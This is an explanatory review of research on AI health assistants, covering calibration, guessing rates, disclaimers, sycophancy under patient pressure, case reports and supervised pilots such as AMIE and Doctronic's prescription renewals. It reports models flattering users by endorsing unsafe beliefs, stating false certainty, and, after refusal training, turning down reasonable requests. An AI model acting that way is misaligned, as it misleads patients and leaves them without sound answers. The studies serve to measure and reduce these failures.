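Researchers test for overconfidence by measuring calibration, which is how closely stated certainty matches accuracy. A well-calibrated assistant is right about 90% of the time when its stated certainty is 90%, and about 60% of the time when it is 60%. If an assistant gives 100 answers with a stated certainty of 90% and gets 70 right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points, and a user who trusted that figure would expect 10 wrong answers but get 30.

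Averages can hide poor calibration. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers at 90% certainty and gets 70 right, then gives another 100 at 60% certainty and gets 80 right. Its average certainty and its accuracy are both 75%, even though it was 20 points too sure of the first group and 20 points too unsure of the second. Researchers therefore group answers by stated certainty and average the size of the gap between certainty and accuracy across groups, giving larger groups more weight. This average is the expected calibration error, which is 20 points here.

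### Internal, stated and perceived certainty

A language model's internal uncertainty shows up in the probabilities it gives to possible next words. Before it answers "A" to a multiple-choice question, it might give A a probability of 40% and B 35%. But the model also generates its stated certainty as text, so it can write that it is 95% sure whatever those probabilities were. How certain the answer seems to a reader also depends on its tone and on what the reader already believed.

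Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, gave five models 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams and asked how confident they were in each answer. The researchers then repeated the test, replacing the right option with a statement that there was not enough information to decide.

| Model | Right answers | Average stated certainty | Expected calibration error | Chose "not enough information" once the right option was gone |
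|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 80.9% | 4.0 points | 19.2% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 90.9% | 11.9 points | 38.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 70.6% | 90.1% | 19.3 points | 36.8% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 75.0% | 90.8% | 17.1 points | 15.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.8% | 98.7% | 48.9 points | 23.8% |

GPT-5, the newest of the five, was well calibrated on the ordinary questions, while Mistral expressed near certainty in every answer and was wrong half the time. Size alone doesn't seem to prevent overconfidence. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) tested three families of open models on questions about medical images and found all of them overconfident, including the larger ones.

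When the right option was missing, every model usually picked a wrong one. GPT-5 declined to answer half as often as GPT-4o, but its confidence fell. It gave a wrong answer with more than 80% confidence on 19% of the questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4o.

The same test shows how far internal and stated certainty can differ. Llama 3's internal probability for the options it chose averaged 28%, barely more than the 25% that an even split between four options would give, yet its average stated certainty was 97%. GPT-4o's two figures were close, at 88% and 86%, but both were far too high. (The researchers couldn't get internal probabilities for GPT-5.)

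Part of this failure may come from the test's wording. The questions still contained enough information to work out the answer, so a model that knew the answer had some reason not to choose "not enough information". *CLEAR* (2026) reports a similar effect of wording on a set of clinical cases where none of the suggested answers was right. GPT-5.2 declined to answer more than half the time when the option to decline read "none of the above", but only 25% of the time when it read "I don't know", which is the kind of answer patients often need.

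Tahermazandarani and colleagues also added notes to the original questions warning that clinical details might be missing. The models' certainty barely changed. The researchers count this as a failure, but there was little reason for it to fall, since the facts in the questions were the same and the models were right about as often as before.

A small pilot had more favourable results. Nazzal (2026), in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, tested whether GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, could distinguish Alzheimer-type decline from memory problems caused by depression in invented patients. It was right in 93.5% of the cases that had a correct answer, and its stated certainty was mostly too low. All 27 of its responses about deliberately ambiguous cases indicated that more information was needed.

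The model was overconfident mainly when moderate signs of Alzheimer's were mixed with signs of depression. In these cases, it was right in only 4 of 9 responses, with an average certainty of 73%. The nine responses came from just three cases, so the exact figures mean little, but they show that a model can be underconfident overall and still overconfident about a particular kind of patient.

### How often current models guess

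The models in these medical tests are older than the best ones now available. The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes a "hallucination rate" for current models, which is the share of questions a model fails to answer correctly where it gives a wrong answer instead of declining. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives the October figures, and its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives the November figures.

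| Model | Guessing rate | Month |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | October |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | October |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | October |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50% | October |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% | November |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | November |

The 59% is the share of wrong answers among the questions that GPT-6.2 Astra either got wrong or declined. It outscored Gemini 4 Carbon, which answered 58% of the questions correctly, so it got wrong or declined at most 42 of every 100. 59% of 42 is about 25, so it gave at most about 25 wrong answers per 100 questions.

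Gemini 4 Argon answered 48% of the questions correctly and 2% incorrectly, and it declined to answer the other 50%. Carbon answered 58% correctly and about 5% incorrectly. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does and where people turn when a model declines to answer.

The test covers general facts, so its rates don't measure how often a model guesses on health questions. A model might guess less often about chest pain than about history. Still, the range from 4% to 59% shows that developers can build a capable model that seldom guesses.

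### Asking the same question again

A user who asks a question once can't tell how different the next answer would have been. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, put 50 patients' questions to GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 three times each, in a new conversation every time. They measured the overlap between two answers by dividing the number of diagnoses, tests, referrals and other clinical ideas that appeared in both by the number that appeared in either.

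This overlap was about 65% for GPT-5.3 and about 62% for GPT-5.4. At 65%, two answers that each mentioned seven ideas would have five or six in common. The web pages that GPT-5.4 cited overlapped by only 17–18%, so a user who asked twice would mostly get different references.

Some of this variation is harmless, since two good doctors might also mention different tests. It matters more when the answers disagree about what to do. Asking again is a rough way to detect uncertainty in a model's advice, because contradictory answers can't all be right. Matching answers are much weaker evidence that the advice is correct. ChatGPT Health repeatedly rated the same asthma attack as less urgent than it was, so asking again could have made a wrong answer look more reliable.

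### What readers believe

Readers tend to trust wrong answers that are well written. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took questions posted on HealthTap, a site where doctors reply, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four doctors rated the AI answers for accuracy. Members of the public then read a mix of the answers without knowing who or what had written them.

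| Answer written by | Readers who judged it valid | Average trust (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 |
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 |

The differences between the doctors' answers and the low-accuracy AI answers could have been due to chance. Readers were about as willing to follow the low-accuracy AI advice as the doctors'. In a separate experiment, people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, and were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

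Clear writing may explain some of this trust. Readers said they understood both kinds of AI answer better than the doctors' answers, which were sometimes hurried and ungrammatical.

The experiment is weaker evidence that people trust AI more than good medical advice. "Low accuracy" included answers that most of the doctors had marked "maybe", so not all of them were wrong or dangerous. Other doctors who rated the answers without knowing the source found no significant difference in accuracy between HealthTap's doctors and GPT-3. The readers were also only imagining themselves as the patient. People without medical training couldn't reliably spot the worse answers, which is the finding most relevant to current assistants, and there is little reason to think that these assistants' better prose has made this easier.

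### Fewer disclaimers

Chatbots now seldom state in their answers that they aren't doctors. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 health questions to models released between 2022 and 2025 and looked for statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. The share of answers with such a statement fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for those from 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

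The 2022 baseline is weak because it comes from only one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its disclaimers were also oddly distributed, appearing in 81% of its answers about mental health but only 14% of those about emergencies and 0.3% of those about drug safety. The count excluded advice to see a doctor, which may be more useful than a statement that the answer comes from an AI.

More recent figures are mixed. Pu and colleagues counted answers in which the model limited its role with "I can't" or "I cannot". They found such wording in 6% of answers from GPT-5.3 in ordinary ChatGPT, 25% from GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT and 0.8% in ChatGPT Health. But ChatGPT Health asked for more information in 91% of its answers. Asking users when their pain began is a better safeguard than reminding them that the chatbot isn't a doctor, provided they reply.

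Regulators could more easily check what users of the older tools would read, because rule-based symptom checkers and genetic reports have fixed wording. The FDA could therefore require companies to test a report on readers before selling it and to include printed warnings. But a regulator can test only a sample of an AI assistant's answers.

Genetic reports printed specific limits. A customer who reads that a *BRCA* report leaves out more than 4,000 variants learns what a negative result can't rule out. A user can't learn from the warning "AI can make mistakes" what a particular answer might have missed. But some older disclaimers served the seller more than the customer. For example, the first genetic testing companies claimed that their estimates of disease risk were education and entertainment.

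### Do stronger warnings help?

Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested whether fuller warnings work better than the usual short disclaimer. They randomly assigned 500 American adults to five groups. One group saw only "AI can make mistakes" beneath sample health conversations. The other four first read a series of cards, each describing a risk and showing a conversation in which it occurred. The risks were either general or specific to health, and some groups also read an explanation of how language models work.

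The cards lowered average trust in AI for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, and the health-specific cards lowered it more than the general ones. Explaining how the models work made no clear difference. People did not become more confident about deciding when to use AI, although the researchers had expected them to. Their confidence averaged 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

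People's comments help explain this. Many wrote that they should check important information, but few said what they would check or how. One concluded that AI "can not be trusted".

In the group that saw only the standard line, people who knew least about language models trusted them most. The cards reduced trust most among people with little knowledge, who seem to need correcting most. Only the more knowledgeable people became more confident about when to rely on AI. These results come from exploratory comparisons, several of which showed no effect, so they need to be replicated.

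Lower trust is an improvement only if people trust wrong answers less than right ones, and the experiment didn't test that. It also had no group without a warning, so it can't show whether "AI can make mistakes" has any effect by itself. Participants were also paid to read the cards, but someone with a sick child at midnight would probably skip them.

### Can a disclaimer replace "I don't know"?

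When a good doctor says "I don't know", the patient learns that this particular question is uncertain. The doctor can then order a test, refer the patient or ask them to come back tomorrow. When every answer carries a disclaimer, the patient can't use it to tell which answers are uncertain, and it doesn't provide any follow-up care.

The assistant that gave 100 answers at 90% certainty got 70 of them right. A general disclaimer might correct the user's overall trust, so that they expect 70 right answers instead of 90, but they still couldn't tell which 30 were wrong. If the assistant had instead said "I don't know" to 35 of the questions, including 25 that it would have got wrong and 10 that it would have got right, it would have answered the other 65 and got 60 right, or 92%. Its claim to be 90% sure would then have been about right, and the user would have known which 35 questions to take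 elsewhere.

Professionals don't always admit uncertainty either. In the fictitious case of Aoife, a surgeon booked an operation because of a genetic variant that nobody had confirmed. But a doctor who isn't sure can arrange the next step, while an assistant that declines to answer leaves the user to find help. Telling users to ask their doctor may not help those who can't get an appointment.

Too much hedging can also mislead people. One HealthTap user asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, and explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which needs a drainage tube. GPT-3 replied that surgery might help but was "not guaranteed", and didn't mention a collapsed lung. Its answer sounds more careful than the doctor's but leaves a poor option open.

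Hedging can also weaken advice that should be firm. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in every response about a stroke, but a reader who had learned to discount everything a chatbot says might discount that too. Caution also has drawbacks in milder cases, as the German experiment with ChatGPT showed.

Zhou and colleagues suggest linking each warning to something the user can do, such as checking a particular source or contacting a professional. For a headache, an assistant could describe the cause as probably harmless but advise emergency care if the headache is severe and came on suddenly. The user would then know how certain the advice is and which fact would change it.

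## Sycophantic reassurance

An AI assistant may also reassure people because they seem to want reassurance. This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy. A sycophantic assistant might treat the same headache as urgent if the user sounds worried and as minor if the user hopes to stay at home.

A woman whose mother and aunt had breast cancer may learn from a clinical laboratory that she did not inherit the *BRCA* variant that runs in her family. That result accurately reassures her about that variant. A negative result from a consumer test that covers only some variants would falsely reassure her if she took it as an all-clear. Reassurance becomes sycophantic when she tells an AI assistant that her test was negative, so surely she can stop worrying about her family history, and it agrees because that is what she hopes to hear.

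A sycophantic answer can still be right by luck, so researchers test for sycophancy by keeping the medical facts the same, changing what the user seems to believe or want, and seeing whether the answer changes.

Genetic reports and rule-based symptom checkers can't adapt to a user's tone. Every customer with the same genetic result reads the same text. Someone who wants milder advice from a symptom checker has to change the symptoms they entered, whereas an AI assistant may change its advice when only the user's tone has changed.

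### How training rewards agreement

Developers commonly use human feedback in the later stages of training an assistant. People compare pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developers train the assistant to give answers that this model scores highly.

The people comparing answers often can't check a medical claim, but they can tell whether an answer supports what they already think. Suppose they choose the more agreeable of two equally accurate answers 55 times out of 100. The scoring model learns to give agreeable answers slightly higher scores. Training repeatedly pushes the assistant towards higher scores, so a slight preference among people can make the assistant strongly inclined to agree.

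*Helpful, harmless, honest?* describes sycophancy as helpfulness taken to an extreme, because assuming the user is right makes an answer seem more helpful. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* cites a study that found sycophancy in five assistants across four kinds of task and concluded that training was the likely cause. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) cites more direct evidence from an experiment in which models trained to be warmer endorsed users' incorrect beliefs more often.

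### A friend's opinion

Ramaswamy and colleagues included another person's opinion, either reassuring or alarming, in half of their messages to ChatGPT Health. For the 30 borderline vignettes, which had two acceptable triage levels, they counted how often the advice shifted from its baseline level.

Eight of 240 responses shifted without an opinion, and 32 of 240 shifted with one. Ramaswamy and colleagues report an odds ratio of 11.7, which is easy to misread. The odds of a shift are the number of responses that shifted divided by the number that did not. The study's counts give odds of 8 ÷ 232, or 0.034, without an opinion and 32 ÷ 208, or 0.154, with one, which is about 4.5 times as high.

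The published ratio of 11.7 is larger because it comes from a statistical model that estimates the effect within each vignette. Responses shift more easily for some vignettes than for others, and pooling the vignettes makes the effect on any one of them look smaller. The estimate is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 36.6. The share of responses that shifted rose fourfold, from 3.3% to 13.3%, so the ratio does not mean that a shift became 11.7 times as likely.

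According to the paper's abstract, most shifts were towards less urgent care when friends or family played down the symptoms. That majority was 21 of 40, and the 40 include eight shifts without any opinion. The published totals also combine reassuring and alarming opinions. Of the 32 shifts that followed an opinion, 30 stayed within the range that the doctors accepted. For a possible blood clot in the leg, for instance, they accepted either the emergency department or a doctor's visit within 24–48 hours.

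In the more urgent cases with one correct answer, ChatGPT Health under-triaged in 15 of 112 responses when the prompt included an opinion and 20 of 112 when it did not, a difference that could be due to chance. Ramaswamy and colleagues told the journal's reviewers that such opinions seem to have less influence when symptoms are clear than when they are borderline. Their experiment shows that a casual remark can change ChatGPT Health's advice in a borderline case, but not that it makes ChatGPT Health miss more emergencies.

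Some other models may be easier to sway. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave two models all 16 versions of both the asthma and diabetes emergencies, without test results. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 7 of the 16 asthma versions and 9 of the 16 diabetes versions. Its advice varied particularly when the message included someone's opinion.

A friend's opinion is only a weak sign of what the patient wants, but a nurse might reasonably give it some weight because the friend may have seen the patient.

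### Requests that make no sense

In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested whether models would go along with requests based on an obvious error. For example, a request to explain why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol makes no sense, because Tylenol is a brand of acetaminophen (paracetamol). They made 50 requests of this kind to five models that could match the drugs' brand and generic names almost perfectly.

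GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini complied with all 50 requests. The most resistant model, the larger version of Llama 3, refused 21. When the researchers told the models they could refuse, GPT-4 refused 32 and GPT-4o refused 31. When also prompted to recall the facts about the drugs, both refused 47 and gave the correct reason. The models had the necessary knowledge but did not use it when given only the request.

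Chen and colleagues also trained GPT-4o mini on 300 illogical requests paired with refusals. The model then refused all 100 test requests about cancer drugs that were not in the training set, up from 12 before the training. Its scores on general and medical tests barely changed. But it complied with only 15 of 20 reasonable requests, and a smaller Llama model with the same training complied with only 12. The researchers call this a successful balance, but it could leave some patients without answers to sensible questions.

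These models are now old, and someone who confuses two drug names may not be looking for comfort. The study is better evidence that training can change this behaviour than that current assistants still show it.

### When the patient pushes back

People who dislike an answer often argue with it. In *MedPRESS*, Joy and Farhan (2026) wrote 600 conversations in which a user argues for an unsafe belief about medication, self-care or symptoms over five messages. They tested 20 language models, most of which anyone can download, and used another model to judge the replies.

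| Message | What the user does | Replies that agreed with the unsafe belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks about the belief | 5.9% |
| 2 | Cites personal experience | 58.5% |
| 3 | Cites friends, family or other people | 39.0% |
| 4 | Cites articles, videos or posts | 73.4% |
| 5 | Demands agreement | 75.7% |

The models usually began with safe advice and then abandoned it. The lower figure for the third message reflects little recovery, because another 46.3% of those replies neither clearly rejected the belief nor agreed with it. Many unsafe replies also contained warnings. In a conversation about taking two products containing acetaminophen, GPT-OSS-120B gave safe advice three times and then agreed with the user, despite instructions not to be sycophantic. Across all the models, such instructions lowered the share of unsafe replies from 58.0% to 43.9%.

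The worst results came when users played down their symptoms and resisted seeking care. In 91% of these conversations, the model agreed with the unsafe belief at least once. Of the pressure tests, this one comes closest to measuring the kind of reassurance that could keep a sick person at home.

The test was also harsh, because the user's messages followed a script whatever the model replied, and a reply with sensible warnings still counted as unsafe if it supported the belief. The test had no comparison in which the user asked neutral questions, so some of the change could have come from the conversation getting longer.

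A milder test produced much lower figures. In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) asked five models 500 medical questions and challenged each correct answer once with a false claim. The models switched to the false claim 7.0% of the time. The rate was 5.1% when the user claimed to be a layperson and 9.0% when the user claimed to be a physician. Citing several invented sources lowered the rate from 8.7% to 5.7%.

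Both studies tested GPT-OSS-120B. It switched its answer in 0.4% of Ping and colleagues' challenges but agreed with the unsafe belief in 34.9% of its replies in Joy and Farhan's study. Ping and colleagues also used GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, which may have improved its score, although its ratings agreed closely with people's. The difference is probably due more to the type of pressure. Ping and colleagues disputed a medical fact once, while Joy and Farhan repeatedly pressed the model to approve something the user believed or wanted to do. A model's sycophancy rate therefore means little without a description of the pressure applied.

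Manoranjan and colleagues included the neutral comparison that *MedPRESS* lacked. They gave nine models 1,391 cases. Another language model played a patient who repeated a wrong belief in three more messages without adding any symptoms. In 23.2% of conversations, the patient's belief became the leading diagnosis. Patients who expressed mild doubt but suggested no alternative changed the leading diagnosis 65% of the time on average. For most models, neutral questions changed it least, so the length of the conversation can't explain most of the effect.

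The models often started out wrong on the harder cases, so a changed diagnosis wasn't always worse. On the easier cases, which came from medical exams, accuracy fell by 11 to 32 percentage points after the patient pushed for a plausible but wrong diagnosis.

| Model | Changed its leading diagnosis when the patient suggested a plausible wrong one | Adopted a disease that the researchers had invented |
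|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 41.5% | 2.8% |
| MedGemma (27B) | 48.3% | 26.2% |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 79.2% | 50.0% |

MedGemma is a version of Gemma 3 with extra medical training, so the difference between them suggests that such training helps. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna powered the free versions of the two most widely used chat assistants, so they better represent what most people get. These two models rarely accepted an invented disease but often changed a diagnosis when the patient objected.

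### Agreement can also alarm people

In most of these conversations, the simulated patient believed they had a particular disease. The most persuasive type claimed to have a rare condition that doctors had dismissed, and the models adopted that belief in 43.0% of conversations. Another type, closer to someone seeking reassurance, feared a serious diagnosis and argued for a more acceptable one. This type persuaded the models much less often. The averages for the three types other than the rare-disease patient ranged from 12.6% to 21.9%.

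The tendency to agree with patients, which could keep some away from hospital, could also lead to unnecessary scans or drugs when patients push for them. In *SycoEval-EM*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 19 models play an emergency doctor while a simulated patient asked for a scan or drug that guidelines advised against. Over ten exchanges, the models agreed to 44.0% of requests for a brain scan for a low-risk headache, 37.9% of requests for antibiotics for viral sinusitis and 27.2% of requests for opioids for back pain.

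### What users prefer

People tend to like agreeable answers, which gives companies a reason to keep their chatbots agreeable. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng et al., 2026) examined how people respond to chatbots that take their side in personal conflicts. Agreeable answers made people more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they trusted and preferred the agreeable chatbot.

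These experiments were about conflicts rather than symptoms, and a patient who wants to know whether a lump is cancer may care more about accuracy than someone who has just had an argument. But the patient usually can't tell which answer is accurate, and may take agreement as a sign that the assistant has understood. If developers then train the next model on people's ratings, they may again reward agreement.

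Warning people about sycophancy may not be enough to protect them from it. Manoranjan and colleagues cite research in which warnings changed how people saw an AI but not how much it influenced them.

Reassurance can encourage people with health anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder to keep checking. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* argues that sycophancy could also reinforce the fear itself. In its example, a patient asks whether they could have caught HIV from a door handle. An assistant may go along with the fear, list very unlikely ways it could come true and add some soothing words. A skilled therapist would instead help the patient discover that the feared outcome does not happen. The argument is theoretical and does not rest on measurements of patients who use chatbots.

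### Caution and resistance

ChatGPT Health often recommended too much care for patients who could safely stay at home, which is hard to reconcile with a general habit of reassurance. It did so in 95% of responses to messages that gave only symptoms and history, and in 34% when the message also included findings such as test results. For example, it advised a patient with a sore throat to see a doctor in 13 of 16 responses without test results, but in none after a negative strep test. But most models in *MedPRESS* also began with safe advice, so a cautious first answer doesn't show that a model will stay cautious when the user objects.

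In Peng and colleagues' test, two models never agreed to an inappropriate request, seven agreed less than 10% of the time, and six agreed more than half the time. The models had instructions to be empathetic and to follow the guidelines, so a model can refuse even when told to be empathetic. The test did not measure how kind the refusals were.

Newer models did not consistently do better in that test. In the other tests, recent models from the largest companies had some of the best results. GPT-5.4 Mini had the lowest rate of unsafe agreement in *MedPRESS*, at 21.9% of replies, although about half its conversations contained at least one such reply. Models seem to be improving, but unevenly, and a model's size and training may matter as much as its age.

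Pressure from patients also leads doctors to provide care of little value. Peng and colleagues chose scans, antibiotics and opioids for this reason, and because patients often ask for them when they don't need them. None of these tests put doctors through the same conversations, so they can't show whether AI assistants give in more often than doctors. But doctors have professional and legal reasons to refuse, and a patient who wants a second opinion usually has to see someone else, whereas a chatbot user can rephrase the question and try again within seconds.

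### Real patients

All the medical tests of sycophancy described here used invented patients. In the Oxford trial, simulated patients poorly predicted how real people would fare with a chatbot, and the same may be true in these tests. Real patients may give up after one objection, or argue for much longer than five messages. They may also ignore the assistant and see a doctor anyway.

Manoranjan and colleagues describe one real patient, whose story the *New York Times* reported. Joe Riley, an elderly man with chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, became convinced through an AI that he had a rare complication and that the treatment his oncologist recommended would make him worse. He refused the treatment. His son consulted two doctors who had written a study the AI cited, and both said the AI was wrong. By the time Riley agreed to treatment, it was too late, and he died of the cancer.

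Riley's case shows that access to a professional isn't always enough to correct an error. He had an oncologist, and his son found two more experts, but for too long he believed the AI instead. We can't tell from one case how often this happens, or whether he would have refused treatment without the AI.

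## Case reports and supervised pilots

A case report describes what happened to one patient or a few. In 2013 the FDA feared that a false *BRCA* result could lead a woman to have preventive surgery, but it cited no customer who had done so. One well-documented case would have shown that this could happen and what went wrong, but not how often it happens, because nobody counts the customers who ignored a false result or whose doctor ordered a second test in time. Doctors also tend to publish striking cases, so the literature leaves out most minor harms and any harm that nobody traced to a tool.

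### Surgery after a false result

Some people have had treatment they didn't need because a consumer test gave a false result. *False Alarms in Consumer Genomics Add to Public Fear* cites a publication about several people who believed, because of a consumer test, that they or their child might have a potentially fatal inherited heart condition. In some cases, people had surgery or other medical action before anyone established that the result was wrong. Others had no treatment but worried severely for a time.

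These patients had access to a professional, since nobody can have surgery without a surgeon. Someone should have had their results confirmed in a clinical laboratory before anyone acted on them, but the confirmation came too late.

Aoife, the fictitious patient in the article by Horton and colleagues, came close to the same outcome. Her GP referred her to a surgeon as well as a genetics service, although she had no strong family history of breast or ovarian cancer. She was booked for an operation, which would not have happened if the GP had waited for the genetics service before involving a surgeon. The operation did not go ahead, but she still felt anxious about cancer.

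Another of their fictitious patients, Lily, got a false all-clear. She had had breast cancer in her 40s, and her mother had died of ovarian cancer. Hoping to save the NHS money, she bought a consumer test that included a *BRCA* screen, and was delighted when it found nothing. This time the GP knew how little such screens cover and referred her because of her family history. The NHS test found a high-risk *BRCA1* variant. But the referral depended on Lily telling a GP about her result, and most customers don't tell a professional about theirs.

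### Bromide in place of salt

*A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* (Illingworth, 2026) recounts a case, published in 2025, of a 60-year-old man who consulted ChatGPT about his diet. He had read that table salt (sodium chloride) was bad for him and decided to stop consuming chloride. The usual advice to eat less salt is mainly about sodium, and he made this mistake without a chatbot's help. A doctor or dietitian could have asked why he wanted to avoid chloride and corrected him before he looked for a substitute.

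He then read on ChatGPT that bromide can replace chloride. That is true for some chemical uses but not for food, and a pharmacist would probably have asked what he wanted it for. Nobody did the job of interpretation, which is to relate a general fact to a person's situation.

The man had studied nutrition at college and decided to experiment on himself. For three months he ate sodium bromide instead of table salt. Nobody was monitoring him for early signs of poisoning.

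He finally arrived at an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and the hospital held him under a psychiatric order. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 230 times the upper limit of normal. He spent three weeks in hospital. Professionals found the cause only after he had become seriously ill.

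The case shows that a chatbot's answer can contribute to a poisoning, but not that ChatGPT was the only cause, since the man started with a false belief and chose to test it on himself for months. A search engine might have led him to the same fact about bromide. When Illingworth put the man's question to four chatbots in October 2026, none repeated the error. He was more concerned about what their answers left out, which a reader couldn't notice. Four chatbots are too few to show that this kind of mistake has disappeared, but it now seems less likely when someone asks the question directly.

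### A chatbot with a doctor watching

Researchers running a supervised pilot know how many people used the system, a count that case reports lack. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested AMIE, a Google chatbot that interviews patients, at a primary care clinic in Boston. Google announced the study's publication in October 2026 in Schaekermann's *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*.

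The patients had urgent appointments, each about a single complaint. They typed answers to AMIE's questions up to five days beforehand, and AMIE suggested possible diagnoses for them to discuss with their doctor. One hundred patients completed a chat, and 98 of them attended their appointments.

A physician watched every chat live on a shared screen. The physicians had instructions to stop a chat if someone was at immediate risk of harm, if the AI seriously distressed the patient, if they saw potential for clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. They never had to stop one. After each chat, the physician spoke to the patient and could correct any mistakes.

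A physician who noticed a gap could wait a few minutes and address it in that conversation, so the absence of stops doesn't mean that the physicians had nothing to correct. The preprint describes three such cases: one physician asked about more symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come. In the *Lancet* version, physicians corrected or added to as many as six chats, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports that a doctor rated one chat "somewhat harmful" because the mention of a possible cancer made the patient anxious.

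One hundred chats are also too few to rule out an uncommon danger. If 3% of chats needed stopping, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no stops in 100 chats (0.97^100 ≈ 0.048). A 3% rate across all 1,452 of the clinic's urgent visits during the study would mean about 44 stops.

Before AMIE started, clinic staff had also decided that none of these patients needed emergency care, and the study excluded pregnant patients and those with mental health complaints. The study therefore provides little evidence on whether AMIE can recognise an emergency, which ChatGPT Health had trouble doing in the asthma case. The patients also knew that a physician was watching. Brodeur and colleagues think this probably discouraged patients from challenging AMIE with things they had found online, which is the sort of pressure that made other models give in.

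The results were otherwise encouraging. AMIE included the final diagnosis in its list of possibilities in 90% of cases and ranked it first in 56%. Physicians who compared treatment plans without knowing who wrote them found no clear difference in safety between AMIE's and the clinic doctors', but rated the doctors' as more practical and cost-effective. The doctors had an advantage because they could examine the patient and read the medical record and AMIE's transcript. Those who read the transcript before the visit found it helpful in 33 of 44 cases, and in interviews doctors described patients who arrived with a clearer story and better questions.

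But the study had no comparison group, so it can't show that AMIE improved anyone's care. Google's parent company also funded the study. The published paper concludes that the evidence "does not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage, or management".

### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah plans to withdraw human supervision of AI prescription renewals in stages. In January 2026 it began a pilot with Doctronic, whose AI handles requests to renew prescriptions that a licensed professional has already written. The AI can't change a treatment or renew controlled drugs. Laws don't normally allow software to renew prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

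In the first of three phases, a professional must authorise every renewal. Results from the first five months appeared in May. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026) reports that agreement rose to 97% after a secondary review. The AI passed the other 28% of cases to a physician to decide, according to TechTarget.

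Out of 100 requests, the AI would recommend renewing 72, and the first physician would disagree with about six of those. If the 97% applies to the same recommendations, about two disagreements would remain after the second review, and without a physician those patients would get their renewals.

A disagreement between a physician and the AI doesn't necessarily mean that the AI made an error, let alone caused harm. *Healthcare AI*, a State of Utah presentation to its medical board, reports that physicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, and that the system was generally too cautious. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that after about three months, the state had heard of no serious safety incidents, and the worst disagreements carried a "minor-to-moderate" risk.

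These are good early signs, but the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The state has since started an independent evaluation, but it also relies partly on Doctronic to learn about harm. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires the company to report any bad outcome from a renewal "of which Participant becomes aware". A patient may slowly get worse on the wrong drug without anyone, including the patient, connecting this with a renewal.

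The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) was worried about this slow kind of harm and asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. It argued that patients who keep renewing a prescription without an assessment could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a licensed physician was still reviewing every renewal. That answers the objection only for the first phase, and only if the physician checks more than whether the renewal follows the rules. Yesil similarly argues that agreement between the AI and physicians measures how well the AI follows the protocol, not whether patients avoid harm over time.

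The board's argument is weaker if doctors often renew prescriptions with little information. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers this by weighing whether to require access to a patient's medical record against how American clinicians routinely make renewal decisions. Patients may also run out of medicine if their renewals are delayed. Users have praised the round-the-clock service and the choice of languages, but after three months the state had no solid evidence of benefit because it had left most measurements of benefit for later phases.

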